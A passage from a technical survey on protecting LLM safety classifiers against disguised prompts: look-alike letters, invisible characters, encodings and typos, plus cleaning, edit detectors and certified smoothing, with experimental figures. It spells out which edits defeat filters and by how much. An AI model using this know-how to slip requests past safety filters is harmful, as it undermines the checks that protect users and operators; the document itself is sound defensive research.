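*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) tested most of this chain on a Polish safety classifier. Its cleaner replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, closes gaps between letters, shortens repeated letters and turns digits back into letters, but leaves numbers, web addresses and email addresses unchanged. It doesn't restore missing accents, because that would require guessing and the classifier already performed well without them.

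The team applied six types of edit to 520 harmful prompts and ran the classifier with and without cleaning the text first. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the classifier's five categories of harm. They also counted how many of its decisions changed, where each prompt gets one decision per category. The figures for edited prompts are averages over the six types.

| Prompts | Macro F1 | Decisions changed by the edit |
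|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.496 | – |
| Edited | 0.405 | 8.7% |
| Edited, then cleaned | 0.473 | 3.0% |

Cleaning recovered 6.9 points, or about three quarters of the loss. It reduced the number of changed decisions from about 226 to about 78 out of 2,600. The cleaner completely reversed the look-alike letters, so those edits changed no decisions. When the team combined several edits, 7.8% of decisions still changed after cleaning.

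Górski and colleagues call the test "a partly closed loop" because the cleaner reverses edits they had applied themselves. The classifier had also been trained on three of the six edit types. The test therefore shows that cleaning works against edits the team could generate, but not that it works against someone who adapts to it.

It also can't show how many false alarms cleaning causes, since all 520 prompts are harmful. Macro F1 is rather unstable here too, because vulgarity counts for a fifth of the average but had only four positive examples in the team's test split.

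Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested a cleaner on edits it had not been designed for. They used Laya, an open model that reads a text and picks one option from a list. Laya isn't a guardrail, but choosing between "about umbrellas" and "not about umbrellas" would be the same kind of task. They designed the cleaner, which they call a sanitiser, using only some families of edits, and finalised its code before they had any results on the others. It removed zero-width spaces, replaced Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words, and deleted certain repetitions and suspicious sentences.

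On one fine-tuned version of Laya, the unseen Unicode edits made 34.9% of the previously correct answers wrong without cleaning. The frozen sanitiser cut this loss by about a third, to 23.7%. A second sanitiser, which Khan and P wrote with the full list of families in mind, cut it to 1.5%. On the original Laya, the loss was 36.2% without cleaning, 25.2% with the frozen sanitiser and 2.3% with the second. Neither sanitiser measurably changed the fine-tuned version's accuracy on unedited text, although the texts were synthetic.

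The difference between the two sanitisers comes largely from what their authors knew. Khan and P treat the second result as an upper limit for rules of this kind, not as a fair test. But the second sanitiser shows how an operator might prepare for unfamiliar edits. It applied NFKC, deleted all format and control characters instead of one kind, and replaced Greek look-alikes as well as Cyrillic ones. An operator can take these broad classes of character from the Unicode data without having seen an edit that uses them. The rules would still need the exceptions for joiners and mixed scripts described above.

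Broad Unicode rules don't help with ordinary typos, and the frozen sanitiser had no spelling corrector. It was designed for the random character noise and added boilerplate families, but on those it reduced the average loss only from 17.5% to 12.0%.

### Whether to clean the training data too

Mady and colleagues tested whether a classifier that will receive cleaned text should also be trained on it. They trained one copy of their detector of AI-written text on raw text and another on text that had gone through their Unicode cleaner, which doesn't correct spelling. They then gave each copy both raw and cleaned input. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that each combination caught when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms on human writing.

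| Training text | Raw live input | Cleaned live input |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Cleaned | 79.5% | 94.5% |

The worst result came from cleaning only the training text. Part of the training data consisted of the same articles with different edits. Cleaning turned many edited articles back into exact copies of the originals, and the program then deleted the duplicates. In a matched sample, this removed 35.4% of the texts and all examples of three kinds of edit. The detector was therefore not trained on those edits, which still appeared in raw live input.

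The effect came almost entirely from two of the twelve kinds of edit, look-alike letters and zero-width spaces. The copy of the detector trained on cleaned text caught only 11% of raw inputs with look-alike letters and 1% of those with zero-width spaces. The detector trained on raw text and given cleaned live input caught 97% of both, the same as for unedited text.

The 2-point advantage of cleaning only the live input is too small to rely on. Each figure comes from a single training run, and when the team repeated one configuration with three random starting points, the results varied by up to 10.7 points. The failure in the bottom left corner is more convincing because it is larger and also appeared in a second version of the detector with additional features. In that version, too, cleaning only the live input gave the best result. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning,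 since the copies trained on cleaned text also saw fewer examples.

An operator should therefore clean the live input and keep raw, edited examples in the training data. Cleaning the live input barely changed accuracy on two English datasets without Unicode edits, so it appears to do little harm in English. Mady and colleagues don't know whether this holds for non-Latin scripts, and their task, detecting AI-written text, differs from detecting harmful requests. Keeping the raw examples also makes sense because no cleaner can reliably reverse some edits, such as ordinary typos.

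### Which version the main model should receive

The filter reads the cleaned prompt, but the operator can send either the cleaned or the raw version to the main model. If the main model receives the cleaned version, the filter checks the same text that the main model answers. If it receives the raw version, a bad repair can hide the subject from the filter but not from the main model. For example, if the corrector changes "broly" to "body", the umbrella filter finds no mention of umbrellas and lets the prompt through, while the main model reads the original word and recommends an umbrella shop.

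But cleaning the text can make the main model's answer worse. If it changes "AAA batteries" to "AA batteries", the user may get advice on the wrong batteries. If it removes a programmer's indentation, the model can't help with indentation errors. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues also suggest that spelling correction often doesn't help the main model. They tested their repair program with four models on two benchmarks. It significantly improved accuracy in none of the eight combinations and reduced it in one.

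They also asked Llama-3.1-8B to repair prompts before answering them. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, with keyboard slips in 10% of the words, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on. On maths problems, the same method recovered half of the accuracy lost to keyboard slips. Repairs by a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, recovered all the accuracy lost to keyboard slips on the yes-or-no questions but made no difference in the other three conditions. Each test used only 100 questions.

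When Zhu and colleagues instead supplied the original tokens, all four models recovered completely on the maths problems. So perfect repair would help the main model, but an operator doesn't have the original text.

A reasonable compromise is to apply only the safest steps to the text both models receive: NFC and the removal of invisible characters where no language or emoji needs them. The riskier steps, from NFKC to spelling correction, then apply only to the filter's copy. The filter can also score the version without the riskier steps and use the higher score, so that a bad repair can't hide something the filter would otherwise have caught. This means running the filter twice, and it can raise the false alarm rate. If each version has a 2% rate, the combined rate is between 2% and 4%. Using the higher score also wouldn't catch the "broly" question if the filter can't recognize "broly"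 either.

Before switching a cleaner on, the operator should run it on a sample of ordinary prompts in each language its users write, including prompts with code and names. People who know the language should check whether the changed prompts still mean the same thing. The operator should also compare false alarms with and without cleaning, and keep the original prompts so that reviewers can see what users wrote. The amount of text the cleaner changes can itself be a warning sign, as discussed in the next section.

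## Detecting that a prompt has been edited

An operator can also look for signs of editing, whatever the prompt is about. The easiest evidence to collect is a record of what the cleaner changed. A Cyrillic letter inside "umbrella" is much more informative than a spelling mistake, because hardly anyone types one there by accident. Text copied from a PDF can contain joined "fi" letters and invisible characters even if nobody has edited it, so the operator should count each kind of repair separately and compare the counts with those for ordinary prompts.

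An earlier section showed how many odd words a spell-checker must flag before the count is convincing evidence of editing. The three detectors below use other signs of editing: the number of tokens needed to encode the text, words that don't fit their context, and an unstable internal representation. None of them measures whether the request is harmful.

### Counting characters per token

A tokenizer splits a broken or encoded word into short fragments, so the same number of characters takes more tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this to detect such prompts by dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens and flagging the prompt if the ratio is below a threshold. In the paper's example, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens in plain English, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple cipher replaces every letter, the passage takes 294 tokens, or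 2.1 characters per token.

They tested the idea on 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets, encoding each prompt in five ways. The best threshold was between 2.69 and 2.92, depending on the tokenizer, and separated plain from encoded prompts with 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy. They chose the thresholds on the same prompts, but a method with one adjustable number can't overfit much. An accuracy of 99.8% on about 120,000 texts means roughly 240 errors. Even if every error were a plain prompt flagged as encoded, the false alarm rate would be about 1.2%. The calculation takes almost no extra compute, because the system has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

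But every altered prompt in this test was encoded from beginning to end, whereas a sparse edit changes only a small part of the prompt. The umbrella question shows the difference. Suppose that each correct word is one token, as before, and that "umbrolla" takes three. For the heavily misspelled version, "Whare can I buy a chaep umbrolla in cantral Lodnon?", suppose that "Whare" and "chaep" take two tokens each, and that "cantral" and "Lodnon" take three each, like "umbrolla".

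| Version | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51 | 11 | 4.64 |
| Only "umbrolla" misspelled | 51 | 13 | 3.92 |
| Five of ten words misspelled | 51 | 19 | 2.68 |

Half of the words have to be wrong before the question falls below all four thresholds, and even then it only just does.

Correct text can also fall below these thresholds. "Am I OK to go in?" has 17 characters and probably seven tokens, or 2.43 characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan report that the method works on texts as short as about three tokens, but an operator whose users send many brief messages should test it on those messages first.

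### One edit in a long prompt

The average is even less useful for long prompts. A prompt of 400 words with 2,040 characters and 440 tokens again averages 4.64 characters per token. One misspelling that adds two tokens lowers this to 4.62. It would take about 130 such misspellings, or a third of the words, to push the average below 2.92, the highest of the four thresholds.

Sparse typos change the token count of real text only slightly. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues put keyboard slips in 10% of the words of maths problems, the average problem grew from 59 tokens to 62. Replacing a letter doesn't change the length of the text, so the characters per token fell by only about 5%. Harmless fillers such as "um" can have an effect of about the same size. Averaged over four tokenizers, slips in 5% of the words introduced new tokens equal to 1.3% of the original prompt, and fillers inserted at a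 10% rate introduced 1.5%.

A local score avoids the dilution. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest sliding a five-token window along the prompt and calculating the average characters per token in each window. This works well in their example, a piece of encoded text hidden in ordinary text. A single misspelling is harder to find, because five tokens of short English words can have about the same average as five tokens that include a broken word. In the correctly spelled umbrella question, the window with the lowest average is "Where can I buy a", with 3.4 characters per token (counting each space with the word after it). The lowest average in the "umbrolla" version is also 3.4. Both versions pass at the published thresholds, and a threshold of 3.5 would flag both.

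Scoring each word separately works better. "Umbrella" is one token for eight letters, or 0.125 tokens per letter, while the misspelling "umbrolla" is three tokens, or 0.375 per letter. These scores don't depend on the prompt's length. One-letter words need an exemption because "a" scores 1. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used a score of this kind to find words with swapped letters. On its own, it reached an F1 of 0.70 to 0.75, slightly below the full detector described in the previous section.

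A per-word score produces one decision per word, but the operator needs one per prompt. If the detector wrongly flags 2.7% of correct words, the rate estimated in the previous section, an unedited 400-word prompt will contain about 11 flags. One flag can't be enough to raise an alarm, so the operator still has to count the flags and compare the total with the usual count for ordinary prompts.

Some edits leave no fragments to count. A mistyped number, for example, is too short to split unusually. In the team's test, replacing words with homophones, as speech recognition sometimes does, produced no fragmentation and hardly changed the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B. Finding such edits requires a detector that uses context.

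### Looking for words that seem replaced

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use a model called ELECTRA, which already has practice at finding words that don't belong. During its original training, one network replaced some of the tokens in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second network, the discriminator, learned to tell which tokens were original. RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without further training, in four steps:

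1. The discriminator gives every token in the text a probability of being a replacement.
2. The program masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. The classifier under protection scores the original text and the masked text.
4. The program squares the change in the classifier's confidence in its original answer and raises an alarm if the result is above 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3.

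In one example, a news classifier labeled a report about an email scam as science and technology with 97% confidence. After an attack program replaced "fraud squad chief" with three odd near-synonyms, the classifier labeled the report as world news with 54% confidence. RTD-Guard masked the odd words, along with an unaltered "chief" elsewhere, and the label returned to science and technology with 96% confidence. Confidence in world news therefore fell from 54% to at most 4%, a change of at least 0.50. The square of that change is at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

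The test covered film reviews, restaurant reviews and news stories, each edited by four programs that swap words to mislead a classifier. With the threshold set to flag 10% of unedited texts, RTD-Guard caught between 96.3% and 100% of the edited ones across the 12 combinations of text type and program. A check based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, caught between 14% and 70%.

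RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds for 2,444 texts and the classifier alone took 8.9, so the detector makes checking a text take about four times as long. The team describes the running time as only marginally above that of the classifier alone, which understates the difference, but the total is still only about 14 milliseconds per text. A much smaller discriminator reduced the total to 28.8 seconds but caught somewhat fewer edits. A competing method that deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier every time took 384.1 seconds.

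An operator can't assume these results carry over to prompts. A 10% false alarm rate would be far too high for a filter that blocks whatever it flags. The team also left misspellings out of the test because it considers them easy for a spell-checker to catch. The method also relies on the rest of the text to reveal the right answer once the odd words are masked. A news story has plenty of other evidence about its topic, but the umbrella question doesn't. Masking "umbrolla" leaves a question about buying a cheap something in London. If the filter was already confident that the question was harmless, its confidence barely changes and RTD-Guard raises no alarm.

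Most current guardrails are language models without a mask token, but this is a smaller obstacle because deleting the suspicious tokens worked nearly as well as masking them on the news stories. But the discriminator has to match the language of the text, so a service with users in ten languages would need a suitable discriminator for each.

### Watching the representation move

A classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers, its representation, before labelling it. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) measures how far this representation moves when important words are masked. The method ranks the words by importance, masks the top 20 one at a time, and records each shift as a cosine distance (0 if the representation still points in the same direction). A small neural network, trained on labelled examples, then uses the pattern of shifts and importance scores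 to classify the text as edited or unedited.

Masking a word moved the representation by an average of 0.028 in edited texts and 0.014 in unedited ones. Tuck and Verma expected the altered words to be especially unstable, but masking randomly chosen words gave nearly the same ratio between edited and unedited texts, so the instability seems to be at least partly a property of the whole edited text. Still, the final detector was more accurate with gradient-based ranking than with random choice in all 18 test settings.

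These settings combined three datasets of reviews and news, two classifiers and three attack programs. With gradient-based ranking, accuracy averaged 88.5% and ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%. The paper's summary gives a figure of over 85%, but five settings were below that, all with the program that picks replacement words to fit the context. Accuracy was higher for the program that alters letters, at 89.5% to 96.8%. All the edited texts had fooled the classifier, so the test doesn't measure accuracy on edits that failed to fool it.

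The ranking method matters more as the number of edits grows. A gradient-based ranking scores each word by how strongly a tiny change in the numbers that represent it would affect the classifier's output. An attention-based ranking adds up the attention each word receives. On restaurant reviews with one to six edited words, the gradient-based ranking placed more than 80% of the edited words in its top 20. The attention-based ranking got much worse beyond six edits and found fewer than 40% of the edited words in the most heavily edited reviews.

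Any such decline is partly arithmetic, because a list of 20 words can contain at most 40% of 50 edited words. By contrast, the umbrella question has only ten words, so any ranking would put all of them in its top 20. High recall on such a short prompt would not show that the method can locate an edit.

Detecting that a text was edited is also a different task from locating the edited words. For word replacements, settings with better rankings tended to have more accurate detectors. This relationship didn't hold for altered letters, so an operator worried about misspellings has no reason to choose a detector by how well it highlights them.

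The detector's performance also depends on the kinds of edit in its training data. After training on altered letters, its F1 was 0.94 on altered letters but only 0.65 on contextual word replacements. Flagging every text would score 0.67 if half of the test texts were edited. Training on contextual replacements carried over much better, with an F1 of 0.86 on altered letters.

Masking 20 words requires running the classifier 21 times and calculating the gradients. Tuck and Verma found that masking five words gave more than 98% of the performance reached with 50, which cuts the number of runs to six. Their method needs access to the classifier's internals, so customers of a closed filtering service can't use it themselves.

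### Unusual text is not harmful text

All three detectors respond to unusual text, and most unusual text is harmless. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs disguised requests with innocent look-alikes, including a question about why web addresses contain "%20", a request to practise Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters, and "What is the logistics status of order A7B3D?" If each character of the order number takes its own token, the whole question averages 3.4 characters per token and passes the Broken-Token thresholds. But the order number's five tokens average only 1.2, so the sliding window that finds a hidden piece of encoded text would also flag this harmless question.

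Language models also assign low probability to ordinary code, web addresses and mathematics, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that these could cause many false alarms in a perplexity filter. Even unedited Chinese and Arabic have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer, made mostly for English, to recognise such scripts. This stops the detector from treating ordinary Chinese as encoded text, but it doesn't detect edits to the Chinese.

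Dialect is a more serious problem, because the false alarms would affect the same people every day. The published evidence comes from content filters, not from these three detectors. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audited safety filters for image generators in five English dialects. One text filter's rate of blocking harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English than for standard American English. One of the other safeguards stayed robust on harmless dialect prompts, so the gap isn't inevitable.

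Making the filter less sensitive for dialect speakers would reduce false alarms on their text, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that it also reduces their protection from real abuse. An operator who raises the threshold should therefore recheck the miss rate on text in the same dialect.

Any detector that looks for words that don't fit could wrongly flag text by second-language writers. If someone writes "make a photo", a discriminator may well treat "make" as a replacement. RTD-Guard has some protection against this, because an odd word raises an alarm only if masking it changes the classifier's confidence. In unedited text, the strangest tokens are often names and rare terms that have little influence on the verdict. But the unedited texts used to test RTD-Guard and Guided Perturbation Sensitivity were reviews and news stories. Their false alarm rates don't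 apply to code, chat messages or learners' English, so an operator has to measure the rates for those separately.

Training on odd but harmless text reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Oblakov and colleagues applied the same kinds of disguise to harmful and harmless training prompts, so that their filter couldn't learn to treat disguise as a sign of harm. Editing still raised the filter's false alarm rate.

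### What to do with a flagged prompt

No published experiment seems to directly compare the possible responses to an edited prompt, so the choice has to rest on their drawbacks. If a service receives 100,000 ordinary prompts a day and its detector flags 3% of them, as the spell-checker alarm does for 25-word prompts, it will flag 3,000 prompts a day from people who did nothing wrong.

Blocking turns away all 3,000. It also stops every edited harmful prompt that the detector catches, including those no filter could interpret, and it needs no further computation. Blocking is hard to justify for misspellings. Granite Guardian in effect blocks odd spelling, and it raises false alarms as a result. Blocking makes more sense for text that the service's ordinary users hardly ever write, such as a fully encoded message to an umbrella shop's chatbot.

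Asking the user to rephrase delays an honest typist by a few seconds and recovers information that no spelling corrector can, such as a mistyped number. It works poorly for people whose writing contains no mistakes. A dialect speaker would have to switch to another variety of English, and someone asking about order A7B3D can't spell it any other way. Asking also gives a person with bad intentions a second attempt without penalty. If the text comes from a document or another program, there may be nobody to ask.

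Sending a flagged prompt to a stronger check causes only a short delay for most honest users. In the benchmark run by Oblakov and colleagues, guardrails with 8 and 12 billion parameters took 63 to 243 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 14.3 milliseconds for their own small guardrail. If only the flagged 3% of prompts went to the slowest guardrail, the average delay would grow by about 7 milliseconds, compared with 243 if every prompt did.

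Escalation only helps if the second check can handle edited text, and a larger model won't necessarily do so. Probes on a language model's internal states need little compute, but ordinary typos can lower their accuracy. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports that about three common typos per message lowered one probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points at a false alarm rate of 1%. Combining readings from several positions almost eliminated the loss when the edits were in one place, but 3.8 points remained when they were spread through the message. Adding a short fixed text after the message and taking the reading there reduced the loss to 0.6 points.

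The main model can do the second check. The operator has it describe in plain words what the flagged prompt is about, then runs the ordinary filter on the description. If the main model interprets the edited request correctly, the description will probably contain the word "umbrella". This requires an extra model call, and the operator has to make sure that instructions inside the prompt can't control the description.

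For most services, escalation is the best default. The second check should judge the request by its meaning and not count the flag as evidence of harm, because that would hold the 3,000 ordinary users to a stricter filter than everyone else. If the second check can't determine what the prompt means, the system can ask the user to rephrase it. The system should block the prompt only if the second check finds a forbidden request or the rephrased prompt is just as unreadable.

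## Training and smoothing a classifier so that a few edits cannot change its verdict

Besides cleaning or flagging edited text, a developer can make the classifier itself harder to mislead. Training it on edited prompts often reduces misses but offers no guarantee. Smoothing runs the classifier on many randomly shortened copies of each prompt and takes a vote of the results. This makes it possible to prove that a small number of edits can't change the verdict, and such a proof is called a certificate.

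### Making edited training examples

A developer usually starts with labelled prompts, runs a program that edits a copy of each one, and gives the copy the same label. Oblakov and colleagues made 47,421 of their 464,092 training examples this way, about one in ten. The copied label is correct only if the request is still readable. If an edit turns the umbrella question into gibberish, training on the result with the label "umbrella" teaches the classifier to flag gibberish.

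The edited examples need to include harmless prompts, and the proportion matters too. Suppose 60% of the misspelled training prompts are about umbrellas, but only 40% of the correctly spelled ones. A misspelling then multiplies the odds that a prompt is about umbrellas by 2.25, and the classifier can lower its training error by learning this association. Oblakov and colleagues therefore adjusted each kind of edit to bring its share of harmful examples closer to the usual share.

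This didn't remove the problem. Over six rounds of added data and one change of training objective, catching more edited harmful requests repeatedly meant flagging more edited harmless ones, and flagging fewer harmless ones meant missing more harmful ones. Every experiment used a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so the cause could be the data or the model's size.

### What the training gains and costs

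Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, retrained four toxicity classifiers on three unedited texts for every edited one. A program had used the classifier's own gradients to choose the word replacements, so the edits were much more damaging than random typos. Before retraining, the classifiers got almost none of the edited texts right.

| Classifier and texts | Unedited, before | Unedited, after | Edited, after |
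|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Wikipedia comments | 94.9% | 88.7% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia comments | 94.5% | 83.6% | 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% | 82.9% | 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% | 86.5% | 58.9% |

On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the gain came with no loss of accuracy on unedited text. The Wikipedia results are much weaker than they look. Only 7.9% of those comments were toxic, so a classifier that labelled every comment harmless would have been right 92.1% of the time, more often than either retrained classifier. Most of the edited Wikipedia comments were harmless, and the edits made them look toxic. Of the 5,026 that fooled BERT, at most 583 could have been toxic. The 65.8% figure therefore reflects false alarms more than misses.

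The edited texts also appear to have been the ones that fooled the original classifiers, so this wasn't an adaptive test of the retrained ones.

For the Wikipedia comments, Furniturewala and Zubiaga recommend a less demanding repair, which is to switch off the one or two attention heads that the edits exploit most. This raised accuracy on edited comments to 66% for BERT and 73% for RoBERTa, and lowered accuracy on unedited comments by at most 0.6 points. But on an unedited test set that was 90% toxic, the same repair lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 36.9 points. Much of the toxicity detection depended on these heads, so an operator who switched them off would get fewer false alarms but miss more toxic comments.

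Ordinary noise seems easier to train for. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), training on noisy text raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at sorting news by 13% at a noise level of 0.3, while accuracy on clean text went from 67% to 68%.

### Edits that were missing from training

Training on edited text often helps only with the kinds of edit in the training data. In an earlier version of their filter, Oblakov and colleagues left out the training examples typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The miss rate on such text rose from 35.7% to 62.6%, even though the training data still contained other kinds of edit.

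The finished filter missed only 7.0% of harmful requests written entirely in capitals, compared with 4.1% of unedited ones. Its training data included no text entirely in capitals, but it did include text with random capitals, which is similar. The training data had nothing similar to informal rewriting, and the filter missed far more of the harmful requests rewritten that way.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* shows the same pattern in embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. Training on character noise helped only against character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected against it just as well and kept the models robust to changed words.

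Training texts don't need many edits each. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) compared training sets with different numbers of disguises per text. The set that combined all difficulty levels gave the best results overall, and the set with only two disguises per text came second. Training on plain and disguised texts together generally worked better than training on either alone.

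Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) argue in *GuardNet* that varied training data matters more than model size. They trained small networks on many types of attack and on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, but not on edited copies. Their first version scored an F1 of only 0.46 on an unfamiliar dataset. When they later had to remove data with unsuitable licences, F1 fell by about 0.16, and longer training on the remaining data recovered only 0.023. These comparisons support the argument, but only within one small system. The final tests used only 50 and 200 prompts, and larger language models did better on the 200-prompt test.

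A developer can also train for consistency by penalising the classifier when it gives different scores to versions of the same request. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) did this with paraphrases and greatly reduced the number of changed verdicts without losing accuracy on standard benchmarks. The same penalty could be applied to misspelled versions, but its success with paraphrases doesn't show that it would work on misspellings.

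None of these methods gives a guarantee.

### Voting on shortened copies

Randomized deletion, the form of smoothing that Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, introduced, does give one. It has four steps:

1. Delete each word of the prompt with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Run the classifier on what is left and record its verdict as one vote.
3. Repeat this many times with new random deletions.
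4. Return the verdict that wins the vote.

If p is 0.9, each copy of a 200-word prompt keeps about 20 words, with a different set each time. An edited word is missing from about 90% of the copies and can't affect those votes. The classifier usually has to be trained on shortened texts first, because one trained only on complete texts generally does badly on fragments.

*CluCERT* (2025), for example, masks random words in the copies and replaces them with similar ones. This keeps the text more natural than deletion does, but deletion makes it easier to account for added and removed words.

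### Deriving the certificate

Suppose someone replaces r words of a prompt, and we then delete words from the same randomly chosen positions in both the original and the edited prompt. If all r replaced words are deleted, the two shortened copies are identical and get the same vote. Each word is deleted with probability p, so all r are deleted with probability p^r.

In the remaining cases the copies differ, and the classifier might vote differently on them. The proof assumes the worst, which is that every one of these votes changes sides. The original verdict can therefore lose at most 1 − p^r of the votes. If its share was s, then:

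new share ≥ s − (1 − p^r)

With two possible verdicts, the original one keeps its majority as long as the right-hand side is at least 0.5, which means:

p^r ≥ 1.5 − s

The certified radius is the largest whole number r that satisfies this inequality. With a share of 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.51. At p = 0.90, the radius is 6, because 0.90^6 is 0.531 and 0.90^7 is 0.478. At p = 0.95, it is 13, because 0.95^13 is 0.513 and 0.95^14 is 0.488.

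This argument holds however the classifier works and whichever words an attacker changes. Even an attacker who knew everything about the filter and had unlimited computing power could not change its verdict with r replacements.

The deletion rate p also limits the size of the certificate. Even if every copy votes the same way, p^r must be at least 0.5, so no certificate can exceed 6 at p = 0.90 or 13 at p = 0.95. Raising this limit requires a higher deletion rate.

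### Added and removed words

Added and removed words need slightly different calculations, because the edited prompt no longer has the same number of words.

If someone adds r words, they are all deleted with probability p^r, leaving an ordinary shortened copy of the original. The original verdict therefore keeps at least s × p^r of the votes.

If someone removes r words, random deletion would have removed those same words from the original with probability p^r. Copies of the original that lose those words have the same distribution as copies of the edited prompt. The original's other copies contribute at most 1 − p^r to the share s, even if they all vote for its verdict. The edited prompt's share for that verdict must therefore be at least (s − 1 + p^r) / p^r.

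These are the resulting radii for s = 0.99:

| Edit | Guaranteed share | Radius at p = 0.90 | Radius at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words | s − 1 + p^r | 6 | 13 |
| Adding words | s × p^r | 6 | 13 |
| Removing words | (s − 1 + p^r) / p^r | 37 | 76 |

Huang and colleagues prove that a mixture of r edits can't lower the guaranteed share further than r replacements can, so the replacement formula covers any combination. Their table of formulas counts edits from the altered text back to the original, so a word the attacker adds appears as a deletion and a word the attacker removes appears as an insertion.

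### Estimating the share of votes

The true value of s is usually unknown, because a prompt of n words has 2^n possible deletion patterns, more than a million for 20 words. The program has to take a random sample instead. RS-Del uses one set of copies to pick the verdict and a second to calculate a lower confidence bound for that verdict's share, which then replaces s in the formula. If the bound is too low to establish a majority, the program abstains, and the operator has to decide what happens to the prompt.

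For example, suppose 3,960 of 4,000 copies vote "umbrella". The sample share is 99%, and the exact one-sided 95% lower bound is about 98.7%, so the radii stay at 6 and 13. With 99 votes out of 100, the share is the same, but the bound is only 95.3% and the radii shrink to 5 and 11.

At a 95% confidence level, each prompt also has up to a 5% chance of receiving a certified radius that is too large. An operator who wants fewer false guarantees needs a higher confidence level, and usually more copies to keep the same radius.

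### From malware to text

RS-Del was designed to detect malicious software and works on bytes instead of words. Huang and colleagues tested it with a neural network called MalConv on two sets of Windows programs. The results for the first set are below, and the last column shows the ceiling calculated from the deletion rate.

| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median radius (bytes) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
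| No smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median radius is at or just under the ceiling in every row, so for a typical file nearly all the copies agreed. This is possible because the files are so long that one of 250,000 bytes still has about 1,250 left after 99.5% are deleted. The guarantee covers only a tiny share of the file, with a median radius of 0.06% of the file's length with 99.5% deletion. Accuracy also fell much more on the second set of programs, from 98.9% to 92.1% with 97% deletion and to 86.9% with 99%.

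A file can be flagged as malicious with less than a majority of the votes. Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold in this way, which raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at a deletion rate of 99.5%, with no loss of accuracy. By the formula, a radius that large is only possible if about 5% of the votes are enough to flag a file. The lower threshold also shrinks the radius for harmless verdicts, but this matters less because few people try to get a harmless file blocked.

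They also tried six published attacks without limiting the number of edits. Smoothing gave the lower success rate in four of the six, including some cases far outside the certified radius. The certificate gives only a minimum, so the actual robustness can be greater.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to text, using whole words as units. It also extended the proof to more than two verdicts. Each changed vote can take one vote from the leading verdict and add one to the runner-up, so the lead can shrink by at most 2 × (1 − p^r). With two verdicts, the condition is the same as before.

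They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model widely used for classification, on five English datasets. The table shows which of three deletion rates they highlighted for each dataset, and adds the calculated ceiling.

| Texts | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy, unsmoothed | Accuracy, smoothed | Median radius (words) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
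| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

The spam messages and film reviews have almost the same average length and the same deletion rate, but the median radius is 6 for spam and only 2 for reviews. This is probably because the evidence of spam is usually spread throughout a message, while a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. Smoothing also reduced accuracy the most on the reviews.

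CERT-ED's certificates compare well with those of RanMASK, an earlier method that masks words instead of deleting them. A RanMASK certificate covers only replacements, so one added word voids it. In actual attacks, CERT-ED was more robust than RanMASK in 38 of 50 settings. Its advantage was less consistent against attacks that add or remove words, even though its certificate covers those edits.

### Deleting more from longer texts

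A fixed deletion rate suits some lengths better than others. At p = 0.9, a text of 50 words keeps about 5, which may be too few, while one of 1,000 words keeps about 100, which may be more than the classifier needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore raise the rate with the length n:

p(n) = 1 − k/n, but never below a fixed minimum

The constant k is roughly the number of words that a long text keeps. Suppose the minimum deletion rate is 0.9 and the average text has 230 words, so k is 23. A text of 460 words then has a rate of 0.95, and the ceiling for replaced words rises from 6 to 13. A text of 100 words stays at 0.9, so its ceiling does not rise. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group.

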